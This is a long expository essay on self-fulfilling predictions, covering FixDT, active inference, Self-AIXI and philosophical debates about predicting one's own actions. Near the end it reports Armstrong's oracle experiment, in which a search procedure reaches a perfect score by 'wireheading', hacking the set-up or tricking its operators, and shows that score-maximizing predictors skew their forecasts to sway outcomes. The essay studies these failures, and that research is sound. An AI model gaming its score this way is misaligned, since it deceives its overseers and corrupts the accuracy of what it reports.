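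One reader proposed closing this gap by recording which fixed points an agent tends to leave and which it moves to, then treating those tendencies as its preferences and deriving utility from them. Demski was not sure he agreed. He thought a choice among fixed points was a choice among probability distributions, which standard utility theory already describes. The proposal also seems to attribute preferences too readily. Where the newspaper's weekly corrections end up depends on its first forecast, so the proposal would oddly make its preferences about bank runs depend on that forecast too.

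### Learning what responds to a belief

Demski's own doubts about FixDT concern learning. If a robot's designers give it its map, they also give it a list of possible actions, because they specify which probabilities control which motors. FixDT is supposed to work without such a list, so the robot must learn for itself what its beliefs control.

This would be easy if the robot could try out different probabilities and see the true chance that each one produced. It could then plot f and read off the fixed points. But the robot sees only whether the motor ran, and under the epistemic constraint it can hold only probabilities that are accurate according to its current map.

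Two hypotheses are enough to cause the trouble. Suppose the robot wants the motor on, and the motor responds to the robot's belief p along the same curve as the bank's depositors, so that "certainly on" and "certainly off" are both accurate. One of the robot's hypotheses is this true curve. The other, adapted from Demski's example, is that the motor will run with probability p/2. The false hypothesis has only one fixed point, at 0. If it has more than a fifth of the weight, the mixture predicts a probability below p for every p above 0, so its only fixed point is also 0. The robot must then be certain that the motor will stay off, and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted this, so their weights don't change. The robot can repeat this indefinitely without learning that it could have turned the motor on.

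If the false hypothesis starts with only a tenth of the weight, the mixture has a fixed point at about 0.94, which the robot chooses because its utility function favours having the motor on. The motor then runs about 99 per cent of the time. The true hypothesis predicted that figure and the false one predicted 47 per cent, so weight shifts to the true hypothesis and the robot's belief rises towards 1. Two robots with the same evidence and utility function can therefore end up behaving in opposite ways because one started with slightly more weight on the false hypothesis.

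Demski compares this to a known flaw in *futarchy*, a proposal to make decisions using betting markets. A trader who wants to block a policy can bet heavily that it would turn out badly. If the market then rejects the policy, the bet is never tested and the trader gets the money back. The false motor hypothesis blocks "on" in the same way and is never penalized, because its prediction is never tested. Demski suggests that we might even describe such hypotheses as having preferences, and each attempt to rule out a fixed point as a kind of vote. If so, something like a goal could enter through the epistemic constraint, which is supposed to concern only accuracy. The description is loose, though, because the hypothesis that halves every probability would do so for good and bad events alike.

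Demski argues that an agent can learn about attracting fixed points but probably not about repelling ones. Suppose the robot's belief is 0.90, near the attracting point at 1. The motor runs about 97 per cent of the time, so any hypothesis that was pushing the belief upwards gains credit. If the belief is instead 0.45, near the repelling point at 1/2, the motor runs only 43 per cent of the time, and a hypothesis that correctly places a fixed point at 1/2 and pushes the belief towards it loses credit. An agent that can learn only about attracting points may miss the outcome it most wants, because that outcome could be at a repelling point while the attracting points are all terrible.

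When the motor copies the robot's probability, every belief is a fixed point and none attracts or repels. This is Mennen's case, where self-prediction reproduced ordinary decision-making perfectly, and it may be the hardest to learn. Suppose the robot gives a little weight to the hypothesis that it takes action A with probability 0.37 whatever it believes. The true hypothesis, that the action follows the belief, is consistent with any probability, so 0.37 becomes the only fixed point of the mixture, however small the weight on the false hypothesis. The robot then takes A 37 per cent of the time, and because both hypotheses give A that probability, neither loses weight. Its expected utility is 6.22 when it could have been 10. Mennen's derivation assumes an agent that already knows its actions follow its beliefs, which this robot cannot become sure of from its own behaviour.

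Demski presents this as a sketch of reasons for pessimism and says it is not an impossibility proof. Several readers thought it too pessimistic, and one sketched a case in which learning should succeed. An agent watches two switches, one that it controls and one set by a fair coin, without knowing which is which. If the first switch's record heavily favors one setting and the second's looks like coin tosses, the agent has good evidence that it controls the first. The construction works when the switch's response has attracting fixed points. With a repelling response, the agent's map has only one fixed point, so the agent has nothing to choose between.

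Another reader pointed out that every agent has blind spots of this kind. Nobody would ever find out, for example, if doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes created a utopia. Demski agreed that the cases were similar and that the difficulty might be unavoidable. The same reader proposed that an agent could explore, because if it settled on a fixed point that a false hypothesis ruled out, that hypothesis would make a wrong prediction and lose weight. This is correct, and in the motor example one trial at "certainly on" would greatly reduce the weight of the hypothesis that halves everything. But as long as that belief is inaccurate according to the robot's own map, the robot can't run the trial without breaking the epistemic constraint.

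### Active inference and the bias towards success

*Active inference*, a theory of the brain developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, also treats actions as fulfilled predictions. In this theory, the brain works to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses, either by revising the prediction or by changing the world. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the sensations of a raised arm, and the muscles move until the sensations match. Some supporters conclude that the theory doesn't need desires as a separate kind of mental state, since a desired outcome is just one that the organism expects to obtain.

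A system that predicted its future neutrally would have no reason to expect success. So active inference gives the system a second distribution, its *prior preferences*, in which the outcomes it wants have high probability. The system acts to bring the future it predicts as close as possible to this preferred one. In the example with two actions, let the preferred distribution weight each outcome by e raised to the power of its utility, and measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Minimizing the divergence is then the same as maximizing

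4 + 6q − q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q).

The first two terms are Mennen's expected utility, and the other two reward the agent for keeping its options open. The maximum is at q = e⁶/(1 + e⁶), or about 0.998, so the agent takes A almost every time. The full theory also rewards actions that yield information.

The utilities are still there, as logarithms of probabilities. Somebody, or evolution, has to supply the preferred distribution, just as somebody has to supply FixDT's utility function. Some of the literature obscures this by using one symbol for what the system prefers and what it predicts, but a preference doesn't follow from accuracy even if both are called predictions.

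Active inference does help FixDT, because a bias towards success can turn good outcomes into attracting fixed points. Demski considers two places to put the bias, one of which is the motor. Suppose that a motor wired to perform A shifts the robot's probability a tenth of the way towards 1 before acting on it, so that f(q) = 0.1 + 0.9q. The only accurate belief is now q = 1, which is an attracting fixed point. The hypothesis that held the robot at 0.37 starts to lose influence, because A now happens more often than it predicted. The robot can no longer learn to perform B reliably, but this doesn't matter because it prefers A.

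Demski objects that the motor now needs information about which outcomes count as success. He calls this "actuator decision theory". The stronger the bias, the more of the deciding happens in the motor. At the limit, the designers might as well use ordinary decision theory, which FixDT was supposed to replace, and have the motor take the best action given the robot's beliefs.

The other place is the prediction itself. Demski imagines a Popular News Network that forecasts how many banks will suffer runs each week. It reports as accurately as it can, and when several reports would be accurate, it picks the one with the fewest runs. This satisfies both of FixDT's constraints, but the number of runs keeps rising because the actual number is on average about 5 per cent higher than whatever the network forecasts. If a forecast of 100 produces 105 runs, an honest reporter forecasts 105 the following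 week and gets about 110. At that rate the number nearly doubles in fourteen weeks. A forecast of zero runs would be accurate, but it is a repelling fixed point, so honest corrections move the forecast away from it.

The network's executives respond by telling reporters to cut every honest forecast by 10 per cent. On the same figures, the forecast after 100 is 94.5, and the number of runs now falls by about 5.5 per cent a week. Demski objects that the published figures are no longer calibrated, so it's unclear why anyone should still call them forecasts. Demski also objects that viewers may work out what the network is doing and correct for it, and runs would then start rising again.

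The second objection also exposes a gap in FixDT, which has the world react to the agent's probabilities but doesn't specify how the world detects them. Viewers could respond to the published number or to the number they think the reporters believe, and the bias works only if they respond to the published one. If a robot's motor reads one particular number in its memory, the designers settled this when they chose that number. The answer is much less clear when other people have to infer a system's probabilities.

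### Agents that predict themselves but choose by value

A system can also predict its own actions without letting the predictions decide them. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an idealised agent of this kind called Self-AIXI, a variant of Marcus Hutter's AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and plans by searching exhaustively through possible futures. Self-AIXI replaces that search with a prediction of its own later actions. No real computer could run either agent in full.

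Self-AIXI keeps one set of hypotheses about its environment and another about its own *policy*, the rule it uses to choose its next action from past experience. It updates both by Bayes' rule, using its observations to learn about the environment and its actions to learn about its policy. To choose an action, it estimates the total future reward from each option, assuming that after this step it will behave as its self-model, the second set of hypotheses, predicts. It takes the option with the highest estimate, then updates the self-model with that action. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes Self-AIXI as planning only one step ahead.

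Suppose Self-AIXI must choose between action A, worth 10, and an action worth 4, with no later choices to consider, and its self-model gives A a probability of 0.37. It takes A because 10 is more than 4, then raises the probability its self-model gives to A. A FixDT robot stuck at 0.37 would have taken A 37 per cent of the time and learned nothing. For Self-AIXI's current action, the response function is flat at 1, meaning that it takes A whatever probability the self-model assigns. Only one self-prediction is therefore accurate, and the self-model will eventually learn it from the evidence, so the question that was unconstrained for Mennen's agent has a definite answer here.

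Self-AIXI's predictions about its later actions influence its current one. Suppose going left gives a reward of 4, and going right leads to a second fork with a reward of 10 on one side and nothing on the other. If the self-model gives only a 0.3 chance of taking the 10, Self-AIXI values going right at 3 and goes left. The prediction is wrong, because Self-AIXI would certainly have taken the 10 if it had gone right. But it never reaches the second fork, so the error can persist. Demski found a similar problem in FixDT, although this one affects only choices that Self-AIXI avoids reaching.

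Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's over time, given certain assumptions. The proof works because the self-model comes to predict the agent's improvements, so each new choice builds on a better forecast of later ones. They also tested rough approximations of both agents in five small environments, and the self-predicting version did better in three and equally well in the other two. One of their assumptions, called "sensible off-policy", rules out cases like the fork by limiting how badly the agent can misjudge the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Another is that Self-AIXI's hypotheses about its own policy include the policy it follows. They left open which interesting sets of policies would satisfy this second assumption.

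*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a set that does, using a *reflective oracle*. This is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will output, including programs that consult the same device. It avoids contradiction by giving consistent answers, so it selects a fixed point for every program that uses it. More than one such device is mathematically possible, so this solution has a selection rule built in. No one has proven the "sensible off-policy" assumption for any combination of policies and environments.

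Wyeth and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the 2023 formulas, which averages over the agent's possible policies without first accounting for the action being considered. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be a consistent saver or a consistent spender. When it considers saving today, the faulty formula still gives it an even chance of saving tomorrow. Under the corrected formula, saving today is evidence that the agent is a saver, so it expects to save tomorrow too. Decision theorists call this approach *evidential* because the agent considers what it would learn from its action as well as what the action would cause.

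*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) takes the evidential approach further. Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, whereas the agents in this paper have a single set of hypotheses about whole "universes". Each hypothesis describes the agent's behaviour together with everything else, so an agent's own action can be evidence about the rest of the world. Suppose an agent plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets nothing. When the agent considers cooperating, it sets aside every universe in which it defects. In all the rest, the copy cooperates too. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 and defecting is worth 1, so the agent cooperates.

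Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting as if their actions decide which universe they live in. This is close to Mennen's rule of choosing the best self-consistent belief, except that the agent first picks an action for its expected reward, and its prediction of itself then adjusts to fit. In the version that plans fully ahead, the agent ignores its self-model while choosing. The self-model still converges on what the agent does, provided its hypotheses include the true universe.

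These agents must also be uncertain about what they will do. An agent evaluates an action by predicting what the world would be like given that it took the action, and this calculation fails if the agent gives the action a probability of zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require the agent's model to give every action a positive probability, even one the agent will never take. FixDT doesn't need this requirement because it compares complete distributions before settling on one, so an agent can consider B and still end up certain of A.

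## Philosophers on predicting one's own actions

Long before anyone asked the question about machines, philosophers disagreed about how deciding to do something relates to believing that one will do it. They were writing about people, and there is less doubt that people make decisions. David Velleman holds that an intention is a belief that one will act. Isaac Levi held that someone who is still deciding has no use for such a belief, even in the form of a probability.

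### Intentions as beliefs that make themselves true

Velleman set out his view of intention in 1989, in the article "Epistemic Freedom" and the book *Practical Reflection*. As Holton explains it in the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, the view is that an intention is the belief that one will do something as a result of having that very belief. For example, a guest who intends to leave a party at ten believes "I will leave at ten", and leaves at ten partly because of that belief.

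Suppose the same guest could just as well have come to believe "I will stay until midnight", and would then have stayed. The two beliefs contradict each other, but either would have been correct because what the guest does depends on which belief the guest forms. The guest can therefore believe either one without going against the evidence. Velleman calls this *epistemic freedom*, and he thinks it helps explain why people feel free. As *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* notes, this kind of account could explain the feeling even if nobody is free. Earlier causes may have fixed which belief the guest would form, but either belief would still have been correct if the guest had formed it.

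According to *Practical Reflection*, people settle on one of them because they want to know what they are doing and understand why they are doing it. The book opens with someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember why, and stops. This desire also gives people a motive to do what they expect to do, since a guest who expects to leave at ten but stays put no longer understands what is going on. It helps determine what they expect, too. A tired guest with an early train to catch will find leaving easier to make sense of than staying, and so expects to leave.

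This makes Velleman's agent similar to a predictor, because wanting to know what one is doing is close to wanting accurate predictions of oneself. But the guest chooses to leave mostly because of tiredness and the early train. Without them, the guest would still have a reason to make belief and behaviour match, but little reason to choose leaving over staying. A system that sought only accurate self-predictions would be in the same position when it faced an unconstrained question. Habit might settle the choice, since people find it easy to understand themselves when they do what they usually do. The system would then repeat whatever it had happened to do before.

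### Expecting to stumble

An expectation can fulfil itself without being an intention. Suppose a waiter carrying a full tray notices the manager watching, thinks "I'm going to trip", stiffens, and trips. His belief caused him to trip, and he may even have known that it would, but he did not trip on purpose.

Velleman's full definition excludes the waiter because it requires that a desire for the expectation to come true motivate the expectation, and the waiter doesn't want to trip. But an actor whose script calls for a fall can meet this requirement. He wants to fall, and he expects to fall because he wants to. As he reaches his mark, the thought of falling makes him so nervous that his knees give way before he can perform the fall. His desire produced the expectation and the expectation produced the fall, but the fall was still an accident.

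Velleman can answer that the expectation came true in the wrong way. When an actor falls on purpose, his expectation leads him to fall because he wants to do what he expects, whereas here it came true because it made him nervous. The answer is plausible, but it makes the account depend less on the belief and more on the motive for acting on it. Self-fulfilment alone does not distinguish intentions, since the expectations involved in stage fright and insomnia can also be self-fulfilling.

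The newspaper that starts a bank run is like the nervous waiter. Its forecast comes true because it makes depositors nervous, and the newspaper need not want a run. It would resemble the actor who falls on purpose only if it printed the forecast to cause the run.

### Betting on one's own choice

Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, Rabinowicz separates two claims in this slogan. The first is that people choosing among options can't be certain which one they will take. The second is that they can't assign any probabilities to the options at all. Wolfgang Spohn defended the second claim in 1977, and Levi later took it up.

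The main argument for the second claim concerns bets, because many decision theorists use them to measure probabilities. If 45 is your fair price for a ticket that pays 100 if it rains, your probability of rain is 0.45. Suppose you would rather stay in tonight than go out, and the difference is worth 4 to you. Someone offers you a ticket that costs 10 and pays 15 if you go out. The profit of 5 exceeds the 4, so you buy the ticket and go out. A ticket that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same ratio of price to prize, but its profit is only 2, so you refuse it. That ratio was supposed to measure your probability of going out, yet you accepted one bet and refused another at the same ratio. As Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument, only the profit matters, so these bets can't measure a probability.

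In Levi's version, you prefer to stay in tonight and can buy a ticket that pays 100 if you do. You decide both whether to buy the ticket and whether to stay in, so you could pay any price up to 100, stay in, and lose nothing. By the betting definition, your probability of staying in is therefore 1. Levi also held that an act you are certain not to perform is not available for you to choose. Going out is then no longer an option, and the same reasoning rules out every inferior option in every choice. Principles of rational choice are supposed to identify options that a person could take but shouldn't, and no such options would remain. To avoid this result, Levi concluded that deliberating agents should not assign probabilities to their options.

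Rabinowicz objects that you would pay 100 only for the whole package of buying the ticket and staying in. Similarly, a driver behind a slow vehicle may want to pull out and accelerate, but not to accelerate without pulling out. If you have any doubt that you will stay in, buying the ticket at 100 risks losing that amount with no chance of a gain. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replies that this doubt cannot arise in his example, because the package is one of your options and you get it if you choose it. To consider the ticket on its own, you would have to treat staying in as outside your control, and then you would no longer be deliberating about it.

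Levi seems right about the package, but Rabinowicz has a better reply. He grants that ordinary bets can't measure the probability of an act you are now considering, because the offer of a bet changes what you are likely to do, but he denies that the act therefore has no probability. Similarly, a drop of water has a temperature even though a hot thermometer can't measure it without heating the drop.

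Rabinowicz also describes a bet that would not affect the choice. You agree on a price for the ticket without knowing whether you will have to buy it or sell it, so the bet gives you no motive to act either way. Suppose your probability of staying in is 0.45 and the prize is 100. At a price of 60 you would lose 15 on average as the buyer, and at 30 you would lose 15 on average as the seller. At 45 you would lose nothing on average in either role, so someone guarding against the worse case will agree only to that price. He admits that people are almost never completely unsure which side they will be on, and that the method is unpromising in practice.

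In 2007, Levi wrote that people can have probabilities for their own options without contradicting themselves, which is a more modest position than his slogan. He held that such probabilities are useless in deliberation because they play no part in working out what each option is worth. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, think much of the remaining dispute is about words. They imagine an agent whose phone keeps a running forecast of its owner's actions. The agent has probabilities for the options now under consideration if the phone counts as part of the agent, but may have none if it doesn't.

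### Whether the probabilities do any work

The decision theorist James Joyce thinks that people sometimes need to assign probabilities to their own acts. Ordinarily these probabilities don't matter, because the value of an act depends on what would follow if you performed it, however likely you are to do so. Joyce's *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009) examines an exception that Andy Egan raised.

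You are aiming a gun at a king whose death would improve the world. Killing him is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −10, and holding fire is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes their hands shake, so they always miss. The lesion also makes people more willing to shoot, and 70 per cent of those with it do, compared with 10 per cent of those without it. You think there is a 0.3 chance that you have it, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and you lean towards shooting. But three quarters of the people who shoot have the lesion. If you were sure you would shoot, your estimate of that chance would rise to 0.75, and shooting would be worth −5. You then lean towards holding fire, but that suggests your hands are steady, so shooting looks attractive again.

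Joyce models how this ends. Let p be your probability of shooting and m your probability of having the lesion. If you keep to the statistics,

p = 0.7m + 0.1(1 − m) = 0.1 + 0.6m.

Shooting and holding fire are equally good when m = 0.5, which makes p = 0.4. If p is lower, shooting looks better and p rises. If p is higher, holding fire looks better and p falls, so p settles at 0.4. You needed the probability of your own act to finish evaluating the options, and using it brought you to a stable state of mind, but it didn't settle what you do. Both options are worth 0 at that point, and Joyce says that you simply pick one.

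In *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), Alan Hájek rejects Levi's thesis that you can't assign probabilities to your own options while deliberating. Liu and Price quote several of his objections and answer them in *Heart of DARCness* (2019). Suppose that in the afternoon you give yourself an even chance of choosing red wine at dinner. At seven you start to deliberate and, if Levi is right, you no longer have that probability, although you have learned nothing about wine or yourself. You lose other probabilities too. Suppose you are choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and your wife will worry if and only if you go to Iraq. While you are choosing, you can't have a probability that she will worry. Your friends can still forecast your choice, although they know less about your mind than you do.

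Liu and Price reply that gaps like this are common. An airport arrivals board shows nothing useful while its flaps are turning. Miss Marple was 75 per cent sure before lunch that the butler did it, but she is now considering new evidence. Reporting her as 75 per cent sure would be misleading, yet nobody accuses her of breaking the laws of probability. The comparison works better for the middle of a deliberation than for its start, because Marple has new evidence and the diner has only begun to think. Katia Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), objects instead that Hájek never considers the most plausible version of the thesis or the best argument for it.

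Levi agreed that people who are not deliberating can assign probabilities to their own behaviour, so on his view a system that only predicts may do the same for its own output. If it has such a probability and uses it, it isn't deliberating about the output, which suggests that it isn't choosing. But Levi also assumes that someone who predicts without deliberating has no control over which act occurs. A predictor's answer to an unconstrained question settles the outcome, so the predictor can have a chooser's influence without deliberating, a combination that neither of Levi's two cases covers.

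If Rabinowicz, Joyce and Hájek are right, the quick argument fails anyway, because someone can assign a probability to their own act and still choose it. It doesn't follow that the predictor chooses. In Joyce's example, the values of 10 and −10 move the probability towards 0.4, and a system that only predicts need not have such values.

### Reasons for expecting and reasons for doing

In *Prediction and Decision*, a paper for the Aristotelian Society, Hieronymi (2026) distinguishes predicting from deciding by the question each answers. A tennis player may predict that she will lose because her opponent is better. She may also decide to lose, perhaps to save her strength. Either way she expects to lose, but evidence about her opponent bears on *whether she will* lose, while saving her strength bears on *whether to* lose.

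Hieronymi argues that predicting what you will do never amounts to deciding to do it. Suppose neuroscientists put a chip in your brain and tell you that it will make you decide to take a walk at lunchtime. You believe them, so you predict the walk, but the prediction won't make you take it. To walk intentionally, you still have to decide to, and you will do so because of something that counts in favour of walking.

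She also denies the weaker of the two claims Rabinowicz found in Levi, that certainty about a choice rules out making it. Suppose a friend who knows you very well is sure that you will adopt a child, and you trust the friend's judgment. You are now sure too, but you haven't decided, because you don't yet see the reasons in the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, your confidence in the forecast can only grow. A decision is pointless only when the outcome doesn't depend on it. For example, someone with a 30 per cent chance of getting an illness that nothing can prevent has nothing to decide about it, even though they are uncertain whether they will get it.

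The example of the walk does not apply neatly to a language model, because the model's forecast of the next word does produce that word. Hieronymi's distinction between kinds of reason applies better. Software can turn a prediction into an action even if nothing in the system bears on whether to perform it. By her standard, this would be a prediction with consequences, and it would become a decision only if something in the system counted in favour of one outcome.

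A prediction about one of your own actions can still be a reason to choose a different one. White, in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, points out that Spohn and Levi's argument covers only the choice a person is making now. If you are deciding whether to get up, the fact that you will probably stay in bed is no reason to do either. But suppose you are deciding whether to phone your mother on Mother's Day, and you know from experience that you are likely to say something cruel. For illustration, let a kind call be worth 10, a cruel one −20 and an email 3. If the chance of cruelty is 0.7, calling has an expected value of −11 and you should send the email. Calling is better only if that chance is below about 0.23. Self-AIXI uses self-predictions in the same way when it avoids a fork because it predicts that it would choose badly there.

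Berislav Marušić calls this kind of prediction evasion, because you are consulting evidence about something that is up to you. White answers that you can expect to be cruel and still accept that you would be responsible for it. You treat it as something you can't settle now, because you doubt that a resolution made now would survive the conversation.

White does see a limit. He proposes that people may not use a forecast of their own wrongdoing to collect benefits they would have to give up if they were better people. Pierre, for example, is bad at keeping secrets, and a friend has just told him an embarrassing one. He reasons that he will let it out sooner or later, so he may as well do it today, when it will impress the popular crowd. A calculation of expected value could support him, but White thinks he is rationalising. In a footnote that Hieronymi quotes, White imagines a second Pierre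 who reveals the secret now because he would otherwise blurt it out when it would do far more damage. White finds this acceptable. Both Pierres make the same forecast and perform the same act, and in both cases the forecast comes true because they act on it. The forecast's accuracy therefore can't explain why only one of them is justified.

### A man who defies the forecast

Amanda Askell's *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes Bob, who does the opposite of Pierre. If Bob sees that someone gives him a 50 per cent chance or more of doing something, he doesn't do it, and if the figure is lower, he does. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy, provided those people haven't seen the prediction. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has seen its answer.

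Bob's response function is 1 for forecasts below one half and 0 for all others, so no forecast is accurate. The curve is nearly the same as in the Covid example. Askell argues that either the machine can't always predict Bob or Bob can't always defy it, and she finds the second hard to believe when somebody else makes the prediction. She is therefore willing to accept that it may be impossible to predict a person accurately, even with full information about them and no randomness in their decisions. This doesn't trouble her much, because it happens in cases where the prediction affects the outcome.

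The example depends little on Bob's freedom. An engineer could wire a lamp to turn off when a screen forecasts "on" and to turn on when it forecasts "off", and the screen couldn't display an accurate forecast either. The obstacle is the jump in the curve. If Bob's defiance changed gradually with the forecast, like that of the drivers avoiding a jam, the machine could give him an accurate forecast.

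Askell also uses Bob to dispute Joyce's remark that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always a fallacy. If Bob enjoys defying predictions, including his own, then his estimate of how likely he is to do something gives him a good reason for or against doing it. She allows that he may be unable to defy his own predictions, because he might always form an accurate one between intending to act and acting. Velleman's guest, unlike Bob, wants expectations about the evening to come true. How many accurate self-predictions are available to an agent, from none to all, can thus depend on how the agent feels about being predictable.

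### Beliefs that the evidence leaves open

Epistemologists have asked what it is reasonable to believe when any belief would be correct. In a case that the philosopher Hilary Greaves published in 2013, a man is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals whatever probability he assigns it. The response function lies along the diagonal, as it does for an unconstrained question.

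*Permissivists* hold that a single body of evidence can support more than one rational opinion. Their usual examples are people like two jurors who hear the same testimony and disagree about the verdict. Since at most one juror is right, opponents are inclined to say that one of them misjudged the evidence. They can't say this about the leap, where every degree of confidence would be accurate. But they can reply that a man who notices he is 90 per cent confident has evidence that a man at 20 per cent lacks, namely his own confidence, and that only one opinion fits the evidence each man has. This preserves the principle that a body of evidence supports only one rational opinion, but it can't guide a man who has not yet reached any level of confidence.

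Practical reasons usually seem out of place in matters of belief. A large prize for believing that the earth is flat would be a reason to try to acquire the belief, but not evidence that it is flat. In the leap, however, the man's wish to survive doesn't conflict with the aim of accuracy, and many philosophers have therefore thought that he may let that wish decide what he believes. Mennen's advice to the patient with the sugar pill depends on the same idea.

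One objection is that when the man becomes certain of success, he has no more evidence for success than for failure. He knows that certainty of success will make him succeed, but also that certainty of failure will make him fail. He gets evidence for either belief only by adopting it. A related objection is that wanting to end up with a true belief is different from believing something because it is true. A drug that made the man certain of success would also give him a true belief, but a reason to take the drug is not evidence that he will get across.

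These objections would be stronger if the man could suspend judgment. If he has to jump, a probability of 1/2 gives him an even chance of falling, so it is another self-fulfilling answer rather than a way to abstain. A predictor that must output some probability is in the same position. Any standard of evidence the objectors apply rules out either all the answers or none of them, and choosing among them for a practical reason does not reduce accuracy.

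## What settles the answer: scoring, training and search

A system that only predicts may have no practical reasons for giving one answer rather than another, but it still gives one. Its designers determine much of that answer, often without meaning to, when they choose how the system searches for answers and how training corrects it. Two predictors with the same evidence and the same response function can reach different answers because one searches for the forecast with the best expected score and the other adjusts its last forecast towards what happened.

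### Searching for the best expected score

If the forecast is p and the event's true probability is q, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part is the forecast's inaccuracy, and the second is the variance of the outcome, which is largest for a coin toss and zero for a certain outcome. An ordinary forecaster can affect only the first part. When q = f(p), the forecaster affects both, and can improve its score by making the event easier to predict.

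At a fixed point the first part is zero, so a predictor that compared only fixed points would choose the one with the most predictable outcome. In the bank example, this rules out 1/2 but leaves 0 and 1 tied. Oesterheld and colleagues show that for a single event, the best-scoring fixed point is either the highest or the lowest under any strictly proper scoring rule.

Which of the two it is can depend on parts of the scoring rule that don't matter in ordinary forecasting. Suppose the newspaper subtracts the squared error from its forecaster's pay each week but adds a bonus of 1 if there is a run. The rule is still strictly proper, because a forecaster with no influence over the bank gets the same bonus whatever the forecast. But this newspaper's forecasts do influence the bank, so the forecaster earns 1 for predicting a run with certainty and 0 for predicting none. If the bonus were for calm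 weeks instead, predicting no run would earn more.

Stuart Armstrong, who has designed several kinds of oracle, used a numerical example to compare search with other procedures. His oracle forecasts a number x between −5 and 5, and the world then produces a number y. The average of y, f(x), and its standard deviation, g(x), both depend on the forecast. The expected squared error is

(x − f(x))² + g(x)².

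There are two fixed points. The one at −2 repels and has a standard deviation of 1, so its expected loss is 1. The one at 4 attracts, but its standard deviation is 4, so its expected loss is 16. A forecast of −2.5 always produces exactly −3, so it is never right, but its loss is only 0.25, lower than at either fixed point. Armstrong also added a narrow region around 2.5 where the oracle gets a perfect score by *wireheading*, which means hacking the set-up or tricking the people running it.

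He tried three procedures, each for 10,000 turns.

| Procedure | Final forecast | Average outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the average of all past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs | 4 | 16 |
| | −5 in 30.7% of runs | −8 | 9 |
| Try the 11 whole numbers, then keep the best | −2 in 50.3% of runs | −2 | 1 |
| | −3 in 49.7% of runs | −4 | 1 |
| Try 101 numbers a tenth apart, then keep the best | 2.5 | 2.5, by wireheading | 0 |

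The coarse search ends at −2 and −3 almost equally often because they have the same expected loss. The recorded loss is always exactly 1 at −3 but varies around 1 at −2, so which one scores better depends on chance during the trial period. The finer search finds −2.5, which looks honest, but then replaces it with the hack. The coarse search avoids the hack only because 2.5 isn't a whole number.

### Why the best score is usually inaccurate

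Other curves can produce results like the forecast of −2.5 in Armstrong's example. Suppose an event's probability is f(p) = 0.45 + 0.25p when the forecast is p, so that the only accurate forecast is 0.6. The expected squared error there is 0.24. A forecast of 0.65 raises the probability to 0.6125 and lowers the expected squared error to about 0.239. This forecast is nearly four percentage points off, but it makes the event slightly more predictable, which reduces the expected error by more than the inaccuracy adds.

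Stronger influence makes the distortion worse. If the only accurate forecast is 0.8 and the slope of f is 0.4, a predictor that minimizes squared error will forecast a probability of 1, and the true probability will then be 0.88.

The same incentive arises in betting. Suppose a trader holds a hundred tickets that each pay £1 if a bank fails. Buying another ticket at a penny above its fair value loses a penny. But if the purchase alarms people enough to raise the chance of failure by one percentage point, the other hundred tickets together gain £1 in value. So the trader keeps buying at prices above their own estimate of the probability. Maximizing a proper score is mathematically equivalent to trading in a market of this kind.

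For squared error, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the response function. The left side is the inaccuracy. It can be zero only if the slope is zero, so that a small change in the forecast would have no effect, or if the forecast happens to be 1/2. Other strictly proper rules replace the last factor with another that is zero at one forecast at most. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore find that if nature draws a smooth response function at random, under mild technical conditions, the chance that a best-scoring forecast short of certainty is accurate is zero.

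Even when there is only one fixed point, an inaccurate forecast can score better than it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this by starting from the unconstrained case, where every forecast is accurate but some score better than others. They take any uncertain forecast, which some other forecast outscores, and tilt the diagonal (the line where the outcome's probability equals the forecast) very slightly around it, so that it is the only fixed point. Expected scores change only slightly, so the other forecast still scores better, although it is now inaccurate.

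The bank with accurate forecasts of 0, 1/2 and 1 is an exception because the fixed points at 0 and 1 are certainties, which already have the lowest possible loss. Another exception is the case where drivers avoid a road in proportion to the forecast. The only fixed point there is 1/2, and a predictor that searches for the best score finds it at once.

In the other bank example, with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same score, but a predictor searching for the best score would give neither. Under log loss it would announce about 0.97, and the chance of a run would be about 0.94. Under squared error it would announce that a run was certain, and the chance would be about 0.95. The best forecasts near the calm fixed point at 0.1 score worse than these because the response curve is not symmetric. A small departure from honesty can therefore break a tie between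 honest forecasts, here in favour of a run.

### How large the errors can be

The formula for squared error also limits the inaccuracy to half the steepest slope of f, since p is never more than 1/2 away from 1/2. For log loss, the limit is about 0.22 times the steepest slope. If the forecast has so little influence that f never has a slope steeper than 0.1, a best-scoring forecast is off by at most five percentage points under squared error and about two under log loss.

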